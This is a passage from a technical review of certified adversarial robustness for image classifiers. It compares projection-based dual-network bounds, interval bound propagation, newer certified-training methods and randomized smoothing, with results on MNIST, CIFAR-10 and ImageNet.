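The random projections therefore do not weaken the certificates. The trained network is also deterministic, so attacks on it need no averaging. A bad estimate during training can reduce the number of images the network certifies, but it cannot make a certificate false.

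### A certificate that holds with high probability

For networks too large for the exact calculation, Wong and colleagues describe a certificate that uses projections and fails with a small, known probability. It replaces the median with the geometric mean of $k$ absolute values. Li and colleagues had proved explicit bounds on the probability that this estimate has a large error. Dividing the geometric mean by $1-\gamma$ gives a number that is at least the true norm, except with probability $p$, which shrinks as $k$ and $\gamma$ grow.

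The proof needs all $N$ estimated norms to be high enough at the same time, so the individual failure probabilities add up. To make each of them tiny without an enormous $k$, the method computes $m$ independent geometric means for every norm and keeps the largest, which is too low only if all $m$ are. The total probability of failure is then at most $Np^m$. Keeping it below $\beta$ requires

$$p\le\Big(\frac{\beta}{N}\Big)^{1/m}.$$

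The small MNIST network has three hidden layers, with 3,136, 1,568 and 100 units, which need one, two and three estimates per unit respectively, so $N=3136+2\times1568+3\times100=6572$. With $\beta=0.01$ and $m=10$, each geometric mean may fail with a probability of up to 0.26. Wong and colleagues achieve this with $k=200$ and $\gamma=0.22$, but their formula gives a failure probability of only 0.08 for these values, and $\gamma=0.17$ would have been enough.

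The estimated bound is looser than the exact one. Dividing by 0.78 raises every estimate by 28%, and keeping the largest of ten raises it further, so a typical norm comes out about 1.5 times too high. On this network, the method also saves no computation in the input term, because 200 projections repeated ten times require 2,000 random vectors, while the exact calculation needs only 784, one for each pixel. The certificate would be useful only on much larger networks, and the paper reports no results with it.

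The error bounds also can't be relied on yet, because they assume that the random vectors are independent of the vectors they measure. In the training algorithm, the Cauchy vectors that help set one layer's slopes are then passed through that layer to estimate the norms for the next, so the assumption fails. Drawing fresh vectors for every layer would solve this but require more passes.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

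Wong and colleagues could easily compare the estimate with exact training only on MNIST. With the same small network and a budget of 0.1, the certified robust error was 4.48% after exact training and 4.99% after training with 50 projections. The difference is 51 of the 10,000 test images, from what appears to be one run of each. In a second comparison, with an $\ell_2$ budget and Gaussian projections, the projected version had a slightly lower error, 56.32% against 56.48%. The estimate seems to reduce accuracy very little, at least on a network this small.

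Exact training had itself improved, from the 5.82% that Wong and Kolter reported for the same architecture, so some of the progress since then had nothing to do with projections. What projections made possible was larger networks. The table gives the main results, all with 50 projections except the first row:

| Network and budget | Clean error | Clean error of the cascade | Certified error | Reported robust error of the cascade |
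|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, exact training, 0.1 | 1.26% | – | 4.48% | – |
| MNIST, small, 0.1 | 1.37% | 3.13% | 4.99% | 3.13% |
| MNIST, large, 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.18% | 3.67% | 3.42% |
| CIFAR-10, small, 2/255 | 38.91% | 39.35% | 52.75% | 39.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 2/255 | 31.72% | 35.93% | 46.11% | 36.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 8/255 | 71.33% | 70.77% | 78.22% | 70.95% |

A single network reached a certified error of 46.1% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the best earlier result was 80%. At the usual budget of 8/255, the results were much worse. The ResNet misclassified 71% of clean images, and a large network without shortcut connections did worse than the small one. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the penalty $\varepsilon\|\nu_1\|_1$, which constrains the weights so strongly that many filters shrink to zero and the extra capacity goes unused.

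Their remedy was to train a cascade of networks. They trained a first network, removed the training images it could certify, trained a second network on the rest, and repeated the process. A new image goes to the networks in order, and the first one that can certify its own prediction gives the answer. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the cascade lowered the reported error from 46.1% to 36.4%.

But a cascade can change its answer within the budget even when every certificate is correct. Suppose the first network certifies "cat" for an image. It still predicts "cat" for a slightly perturbed copy, but the copy lies nearer to the network's decision boundary and gets no certificate. The cascade then passes the copy to the second network, which may certify "dog". The cascade's 36.4% is therefore not an upper bound on the error under attack, unlike the single network's 46.1%, which is the figure to compare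 with other methods.

The savings in time and memory were clearest in a test on a single convolutional layer with ten MNIST-sized images. Computing the exact bound used up the GPU's memory at about 50,000 hidden units. The projected version handled 4.2 million units in just under a second, and its running time grew linearly with the number of units.

In full training with 50 projections, an epoch took 74 seconds for the small MNIST network and 1,685 seconds for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, or about 28 hours for the ResNet's 60 epochs. With only 10 projections, an epoch on the small MNIST network took less than a minute and used under 700 megabytes of memory. The test error was comparable to that of exact training, which is surprising because the estimator's error is around 50% with so few projections. Wong and colleagues found that noisier estimates narrowed the gap between training error and test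 error, so the noise apparently also reduces overfitting slightly.

### Why interval bounds took over

Later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues obtained better results with a much cruder bound and no random numbers. Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only a lowest and a highest value for every unit. If the inputs of a layer have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $\rho$, a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns them into

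$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad\rho'=|W|\,\rho,$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of each interval. The whole calculation takes about as long as two forward passes, and the result is a valid upper bound at every step of training.

On the network with two inputs, IBP bounds both $h_1$ and $h_2$ between 0.8 and 1.2. The worst case within these bounds, $h_1=0.8$ and $h_2=1.2$, gives a lead of $-0.1$, so IBP cannot certify the input. But these two values cannot occur together, because both units depend on the same $x_1$ and $x_2$. The dual network accounts for this dependence, while interval bounds discard it at every layer.

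Even so, Gowal and colleagues reduced the certified error from 3.67% to 2.23% on MNIST at 0.1, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The gain from training alone may be somewhat smaller, because they measured their networks with an exact solver that had ten minutes per image, a stronger check than the dual-network bound. They also trained the first network with a meaningful certificate on ImageNet, using images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Its certified error was 93.87% at 1/255, compared with 99.9% for random guessing.

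A loose bound can work because the network adapts to it. Training to minimise the interval bound favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. The intervals of an untrained network are too wide to learn from, so Gowal and colleagues introduced the bound gradually, raising the budget from zero during training and mixing in the ordinary loss.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, show how far this adaptation goes. They trained a small MNIST network with interval bounds at a budget of 0.3. Its certified error was 10.68% with interval bounds and 97.77% with the bound of Wong and Kolter, which is normally much tighter. The dual network's fixed slopes partly explain the gap. They make the calculation linear, as the projections require, but in effect they allow an unstable unit to have a negative output, which interval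 bounds rule out.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at why training with the dual-network bound did so badly at large budgets. As the budget rose, the certified error climbed, and the weights in one layer of their test network stopped growing and then began to shrink. They suspect that the bound regularises the network too strongly, which is consistent with Wong and colleagues' earlier observation of unused filters.

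Their own method, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the hidden units and a tighter linear bound only for the true class's final leads over the other classes. This avoids the quadratic computation without relying on random estimates. On a small MNIST network, the dual-network method with 50 Cauchy projections was 8 times slower than CROWN-IBP and took 4 times as much memory. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified error was 46.03% with CROWN-IBP, 46.11% with projections and 55.88% with plain intervals. The older projection method was therefore competitive on accuracy at small budgets but needed more time and memory, and at 8/255 it was worse on all three.

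### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

The leading methods for ReLU networks still rest on intervals, but they have brought the attack search back. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes the reasoning. Adversarial training produces accurate networks that are almost impossible to certify, and interval training produces certifiable ones that are much less accurate. A mixture of the two does better than either. In MTL-IBP, one of the simplest such methods, the loss is

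$$\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}}.$$

The mixture need not be an upper bound, so, as with the Cauchy projections, training uses a fast surrogate and a slower calculation certifies the result afterwards. Here that calculation is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases by whether individual units are on or off, and continues until it has settled every case or run out of time.

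De Palma's own method, CC-Dist, trains the certified network to produce features similar to those of a teacher, a network that has already had adversarial training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) matches the teacher's predicted probabilities instead. Its method, AD-CERT, takes as much computation as interval training and PGD training together, plus one forward pass through the teacher.

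The teachers show how far accuracy under attack can exceed certified accuracy. The CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255 classified 42.0% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. The AD-CERT network trained from it had 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy, so its true worst-case accuracy is known to within a percentage point. However, its clean accuracy was 53.7%, down from the teacher's 73.6%.

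| Certified error | Reported by | MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual network, 50 projections (2018) | Wong and colleagues | 3.67% | 46.11% | 78.22% |
| IBP (2018) | Gowal and colleagues | 2.23% | – | 67.96% |
| CROWN-IBP (2019) | Zhang and colleagues | – | 46.03% | 66.94% |
| CC-Dist (2026) | Melis and colleagues | – | 35.40% | 64.48% |
| AD-CERT (2026) | Melis and colleagues | 1.47% | 34.92% | 64.16% |

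The mixed losses brought a clear improvement at 2/255, but at 8/255 the certified error has fallen by less than three percentage points since 2019. Melis and colleagues list one better result at 8/255, a certified error of 59.61% for SortNet, whose architecture prevents its output from changing faster than its input. The best adversarially trained networks have much lower error under attack, though their robustness is not proven.

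Some of the progress may also reflect better tuning. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) tuned four methods with the same budget of 300 training runs per benchmark. It confirmed a finding from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark, that the methods all reach about the same certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Plain IBP, from 2018, reached a certified error of 64.65% there, slightly better than the 64.73% of the much newer MTL-IBP. At 2/255, MTL-IBP was still clearly better, with 35.46% against 44.01% for IBP.

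At 1/255, their retuned MTL-IBP also certified 30.7% of the images in TinyImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. Melis and colleagues report 28.2% for AD-CERT as the best result on this benchmark, but they compared it with an older MTL-IBP figure of 27.7%, so the ranking of the newest methods is uncertain.

All these numbers are probably somewhat too good, because papers in this field commonly choose settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with settings chosen on separate images. At 2/255 the results were worse for every method. They also found that most of the verification time made little difference. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208 without changing which settings came out best.

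## What random noise can guarantee

The certificates in the previous section are calculated from a network's weights, which becomes impractical for very large networks. Testing with random noise doesn't require knowing the weights, since anyone can add noise to an image and check whether the prediction changes. Passing this test, however often, proves nothing about the worst perturbation. But if the classifier itself takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, a large enough majority proves that no perturbation up to a certain length can change the result. One such proof can take 100,000 forward passes, and several papers from 2026 try to reduce this number.

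### What passing random tests proves

Suppose that a share $p$ of random perturbations changes the prediction for an image. The probability that none of $n$ independent draws changes it is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of $n$ random draws causes a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. One failure in 100 draws raises the limit from 3% to 4.7%. Showing that fewer than one perturbation in a million causes a failure takes about three million draws per image, with no failures. These limits hold for any network and any number of dimensions.

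Guarantees from random noise only cover perturbations drawn from the same distribution as the test noise, and an attacker doesn't draw at random. Take a CIFAR-10 image with $d=3{,}072$ coordinates and an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$, and suppose the decision boundary is flat and $\varepsilon/10$ away. The tester adds Gaussian noise, drawing each coordinate from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. In many dimensions, the length of such noise is nearly always close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, as *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) notes, so setting $\sigma=\varepsilon/\sqrt d$ gives perturbations with length close to the full budget $\varepsilon$.

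Whether a perturbation crosses the boundary depends only on its component along the gradient. For random noise, this component has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3072}$, or $0.018\,\varepsilon$. To cross, it must be at least 5.54 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 1.5 in 100 million. A million random tests would produce no crossing 98.5% of the time, even though an attacker who follows the gradient can cross the boundary with a tenth of the budget.

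The 2023 paper defines average-case robustness as the probability that noise leaves the prediction unchanged. In these terms, worst-case robustness means a probability of exactly 1. In the example the probability is 0.999999985, so it would take about 200 million random draws to be 95% sure of seeing a failure.

### Robustness to most perturbations

A tiny failure rate is a weakness if somebody is looking for the failures. If nobody is, the rate itself may be a sensible thing to reduce. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a sliding scale between random and worst-case perturbations. Their measure is

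$$\Big(\mathbb E_{\delta}\big[L(x+\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q},$$

where $\delta$ is a random perturbation and a larger $q$ gives more weight to high losses. If the loss is 10 for 1% of the perturbations and 0.1 for the rest, the measure is 0.2 at $q=1$, 6.3 at $q=10$ and 9.5 at $q=100$.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that this quantity is hard to compute during training and that $q$ has no obvious meaning. They use a tolerance $\rho$ instead. A network is probabilistically robust at an image $x$ with label $y$ if

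$$P_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)\ne y\big]\le\rho,$$

so at $\rho=0.01$ it has to classify at least 99% of the perturbed images correctly. Training needs a smooth loss, and for this they take the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of the perturbations, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big(\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb E_{\delta}\big[\max(0,\,L(x+\delta)-\alpha)\big]\Big).$$

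With 100 draws and $\rho=0.05$, this is the average of the five highest losses. The search for $\alpha$ involves one number per image and is convex for every network, while PGD searches thousands of coordinates of a loss with many peaks.

They justify this goal by arguing that adversarial training sacrifices a lot of accuracy to guard against very rare events. They support this by analyzing a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes. If the classifier only has to withstand a share $1-\rho$ of the perturbations in an $\ell_2$ ball, the extra error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$, however small $\rho$ is, but it does not vanish if the classifier has to withstand all of them.

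The lemma behind this result also shows how little the goal demands. To reach tolerance $\rho$, the boundary only has to be at a distance of about

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt d}.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of bell-curve draws falls, for instance 2.33 for 99%. On CIFAR-10 with $\rho=0.01$, the distance is $0.042\,\varepsilon$. Robustness to 99% of perturbations adds little difficulty in this model because it requires protection only against perturbations up to about 4% of the budget.

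The experiments fit this. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and uniform noise, Robey and colleagues report:

| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Robust at $\rho=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Training on random noise | 94.21% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| Method of Rice and colleagues | 85.07% | 3.24% | 74.76% |
| PGD training | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
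| Method of Robey and colleagues | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

Their method scores higher than PGD training on the measure it trains for, and it loses very little clean accuracy. Most of its lead over PGD training comes from higher clean accuracy. For the PGD-trained network, the number of images that pass the noise test is 97.6% of the number classified correctly without noise, compared with 94.4% for theirs.

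A network with 0.71% accuracy under attack (middle column) has no defence against an attacker, even though it handles nearly every random perturbation. The goal makes more sense for disturbances like sensor noise, which nobody chooses to cause an error. Even then, the noise in training has to resemble the disturbances the network will meet, and independent changes to every colour value are not much like fog or motion blur. Robey and colleagues leave more general disturbances to future work.

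### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gets a worst-case guarantee from the same noise by changing the classifier. It starts from any network $f$ and defines a new classifier $g$ that returns the class $f$ most often gives to noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Lécuyer and colleagues used the idea for the first certified classifier on ImageNet, but their guarantee was looser than it had to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible one. If $f$ gives class $A$ to a share $p>\tfrac12$ of the noisy copies, then $g$ predicts $A$ for every perturbed image $x+\delta$ with

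$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With colour values between 0 and 1, $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is $0.5\times2.33=1.16$.

The proof looks for the least favourable network. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. All that is known about $f$ is that it gives $A$ to a share $p$ of the original cloud, so suppose it places the other classes wherever they would gain the most from the move. The best place for them is everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. For this network, the share of votes for $A$ after the move is

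$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

and no other network with the same $p$ can do worse. In the worked case, a perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the share from 99% to 91%, one of length 1 to 63%, and one of length 1.16 to 50%, where the majority is gone.

The formula also explains the earlier counterexample, where the share of unchanged predictions was 0.999999985 and $\sigma$ was $0.018\,\varepsilon$. It gives a radius of $5.54\times0.018\,\varepsilon=0.1\,\varepsilon$, which is the distance to the boundary. The tester used noise whose length equaled the budget and concluded that the network was safe for the whole budget, but the test only showed safety for a tenth of it.

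To certify a useful radius, the noise therefore has to be far longer than the perturbations. At $\sigma=0.5$ its typical length on a CIFAR-10 image is 28, or 24 times the radius of 1.16. An ordinary network is not trained on such grainy images, so Cohen and colleagues train $f$ on images with the same amount of noise. Noise augmentation gives a single network almost no protection, but it keeps $p$ high in the vote.

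### What the certificate covers

The guarantee belongs to the voting classifier $g$. A tiny perturbation may still fool the network $f$ when it classifies a single copy. Nor can anyone compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate $A$.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for $A$.
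3. Use the count to find a lower limit $\underline p$ that the true share exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $\underline p$ is above one half, return $A$ and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the class that won the first count may have won partly by luck. If $A$ gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes at $\sigma=0.5$, the certified radius is 1.15. If it gets the same share of only 1,000 votes, the radius falls to about 0.99. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only $3.8\,\sigma$, and reaching $4\,\sigma$ takes a unanimous vote of more than 200,000.

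The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the noise draws were unrepresentative, so we should expect up to ten false certificates in a test set of 10,000 images.

When making predictions, the classifier usually takes a vote of far fewer copies and abstains when the result is close. An attacker can exploit this without leaving the certified ball by choosing a perturbation that brings the vote close to one half. The majority class stays the same, but a small sample is often not enough to identify it, so the classifier abstains.

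On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A perturbation of length 1 could change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the 0 to 255 scale. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers clean accuracy, so the three classifiers had clean accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44%. Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with the dual-network method of Wong and colleagues, using the same small network for both. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, but its certificates hold only with high probability, whereas those of the dual-network method are deterministic.

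### Where the cost goes

Training the network for smoothing takes 1 unit per step, the same as ordinary training. The extra computation comes in certification, which took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would therefore take about 42 hours.

Replacing 7-step PGD training with noise training saves 7 forward-and-backward passes per image, or 10.5 million over 30 epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the saving equals the compute needed to certify about 300 images. Smoothing therefore takes relatively little compute when someone trains large networks and certifies few predictions, but a great deal if they have to certify every prediction.

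Predictions without a certificate need fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds and the classifier abstained on 12% of the images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies.

### Other norms and projected noise

An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that moves each of $d$ coordinates by $\varepsilon$ has Euclidean length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so an $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ covers an $\ell_\infty$ budget of only $R/\sqrt d$. The radius of 1.16 covers 5.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image but 0.8/255 on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which is less than the smallest step in an 8-bit file. Certifying the photograph at 4/255 would take an $\ell_2$ radius of 6.1, twice the radius at which Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of the images.

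A better conversion can't strengthen the guarantee as long as the noise is Gaussian. Cohen and colleagues proved that for every perturbation longer than $R$, there is a network with the same vote share at $x$ whose majority vote changes under that perturbation. The corners of the $\ell_\infty$ cube are perturbations of length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so this result applies to them whenever $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ exceeds $R$.

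Higher resolution does let an image tolerate more noise. Enlarging an image from 56 to 224 pixels a side replaces each original pixel with 16, and averaging those 16 reduces the noise by a factor of four, so the enlarged image can tolerate four times as much. This offsets the fourfold increase in $\sqrt d$ and keeps the $\ell_\infty$ radius from shrinking, but only if the extra pixels add no detail that the network needs.

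Another idea is to project the noisy image onto a few directions before classifying it. Let $P$ be a matrix with $m$ perpendicular rows of length 1, and let the network see only $P(x+\eta)$. The proof then works in $m$ dimensions, and the majority stays the same whenever

$$\|P\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Perturbations perpendicular to all the rows of $P$ have no effect, whatever their length, and projection removes most of a random perturbation's length when $m$ is small compared with $d$. But an attacker who knows $P$ can choose a perturbation that lies entirely in the span of those rows, which keeps its full length, so the worst-case $\ell_2$ radius for a given $p$ is still $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

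For $\ell_\infty$ budgets, a random subspace of very few dimensions increases the certified radius by at most about a quarter. The projection also discards most of the image, which is likely to lower $p$. Directions fitted to the data, such as the leading principal components, would keep more of the information the network uses.

### One epoch in place of the vote

Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, tried to do without the vote. They train a second network $h$ to return directly what $f$ would return on average over many noisy copies, so that one forward pass is enough. Training starts from the finished network $f$, ignores the labels, and minimises

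$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\tfrac12\big\|\mathrm{softmax}\,h(x)-\mathrm{softmax}\,f(x)\big\|_2^2+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|J_h(x)\|_F^2\Big],$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and $J_h$ is the Jacobian of $h$. The first term keeps $h$ close to $f$, and the second flattens it.

The justification comes from the physics of heat flow. Averaging a function over Gaussian noise smooths it just as heat flow evens out the temperatures in a solid, and a short step of heat flow minimises a loss of this form. The derivation assumes that the images are spread evenly over the input space, which they are not.

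The method estimates the Jacobian norm with ten random projections in the output space, much as Hoffman and colleagues do, but uses differences between nearby points to avoid double backpropagation. In the published formula, the entries of the random vectors have variance $1/C$ for $C$ classes, and the ten results are added up. On average, the sum is $10/C$ times the squared norm, which is correct for CIFAR-10's 10 classes but a hundred times too small for ImageNet's 1,000.

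On ImageNet, one epoch of this training followed 29 epochs of ordinary training. That epoch takes more computation than an ordinary one because each random vector requires its own backward pass and an additional forward pass. On CIFAR-10, the method ran for five rounds of 200 epochs and took five times as long as training the original network.

The resulting ImageNet network had a top-5 accuracy of 86.1%, against 85.3% for the smoothed network of Cohen and colleagues. It classified an image in 0.011 seconds, while the smoothed network took 0.093. For the median image, PGD needed a perturbation of length 2.76 to push the correct class out of the top five, compared with 1.03 for an undefended network. The improvement was much smaller under DDN, an attack that searches for the shortest successful perturbation, where the length rose from 0.86 to 1.07. A smoothed network whose training included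 one PGD step did best against PGD, at 3.56.

The paper calls the new network certified because of a theorem about Gaussian averages. If the outputs of $h$ are exactly the Gaussian averages of a function with values between 0 and 1, the top class stays the same for all perturbations shorter than $\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}$ times the gap between the two largest outputs. But training makes $h$ only approximately equal to such an average, and nothing limits the error. The paper instead computes its certified accuracies with the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues, using 1,000 noisy copies of each image. These accuracies hold for a vote over $h$'s predictions on the noisy copies, which is slower than running $h$ once, and there is no proof for a single run.

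One epoch of this training can still help prepare a network for smoothing. When Campbell and colleagues applied it to an adversarially trained network, the network's median certified radius rose from 0.08 to 0.42.

### Better certificates from the same noise

Some recent methods improve the certificates without reducing the computation they require. A single value of $\sigma$ is a compromise, since small radii need little noise and large radii need a lot. Choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image could avoid this compromise, but an attacker's perturbation could then change $\sigma$ as well. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) prevents this by selecting the noise level with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certificate. The final radius is the smaller of the two radii, and the failure probabilities add up. This takes about 60% more computation at prediction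 time. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 15% to 20% more images at radii between 0.5 and 1.0 than earlier methods with a variable noise level.

Another change is to discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count only the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can produce false certificates. In the paper's example, the input is a single number and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The network is confident only below $-1$, where it predicts class 0, and above 1, where it predicts class 1. For an input of $-0.1$, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. That radius is too large, because the vote is tied at an input of 0, only 0.1 away, and class 1 wins above 0.

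The formula fails because the share of discarded copies changes as the input moves. The remedy is to count votes as a share of all copies, including the discarded ones. Class 0 then has 18.4% and class 1 has 13.6%. The version of the formula for two competing shares gives

$$\tfrac12\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.184)-\Phi^{-1}(0.136)\big)=\tfrac12(-0.9+1.1)=0.1,$$

which is the true distance. This takes no extra forward passes. Khilji and colleagues also found an existing image classifier with a confidence filter whose prediction changed inside the radius computed the wrong way.

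### Cheaper certificates in 2026

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy forward passes with a calculation. They treat the network as linear around the image up to its last layer, so Gaussian noise in the input gives approximately Gaussian noise in the scores. They convert this into a distribution over class probabilities and draw the votes from it, which takes hardly any computation. They report using nearly ten times less computation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. The network also needs no training on noisy images.

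They describe the certificates as formally valid, but the statistical bound covers only the error from drawing a limited number of votes, not the difference between the simplified network and the real one. The linear approximation is for small noise, but at $\sigma=0.25$ the noise on an ImageNet photograph has a typical length of 97. If the simplified network gives the winning class a larger share of votes than the real network does, the certified radius is too large.

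*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proves an explicitly weaker guarantee. Its method, ProxC, uses a proxy certificate, a quick test that adds noise to the image once and approves the prediction if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. For a tolerance of 5%, the guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future images have a prediction that is approved even though a perturbation has changed it. This holds even if an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the radius for every image, as long as the attacker cannot know the noise in advance.

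Such a guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over images and not for each one. The threshold comes from a calibration set of 200 to 500 unlabelled images:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on every calibration image.
2. Add noise to each image once and record the network's confidence.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the images that failed the full certificate.

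The permitted share of wrong approvals in the last step has to be below 5%, because the calibration images are clean and an attacker can shift a future image by up to $r$. By the smoothing theorem, such a shift can raise the probability of approval from $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-r/\sigma)$ to at most 5%. At $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.14$, the permitted share is 2.7%, which allows 12 wrong approvals among 500 images after a small correction for the size of the set. At $r=0.5$ it is 0.4%, which allows one. At $r=0.75$ it is 0.08%, which would require about 1,200 calibration images, and ProxC has no result at that radius.

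On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, full smoothing with 2,000 forward passes per image certified 70.1% of the predictions. ProxC needed 51 passes, 50 for the vote on the label and one for the proxy, and approved 56.1%, with a false-approval rate of 2.3%. Counting only correct predictions, the figures were 56.1% for smoothing and 48.5% for ProxC, compared with 41.2% for the best deterministic certificate in the paper, which holds for every image. The gap between smoothing and ProxC grows with the radius. At 0.5, smoothing certified 54.7% of the predictions and ProxC approved 29.0%.

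ProxC can also filter the images first, so that only those it rejects need the full certificate. This took 829 passes on average and approved 72.4% of images, slightly more than smoothing alone, because the total includes ProxC's false approvals.

Because the 5% limit on false approvals is an average, the rate may be higher for a rare class or an unusual kind of image. The guarantee also no longer applies if future images differ systematically from the calibration set. An attacker who can choose both the image and the perturbation could look for an image that the proxy wrongly approves. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore suggest the method for jobs that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which predictions need the full certificate.
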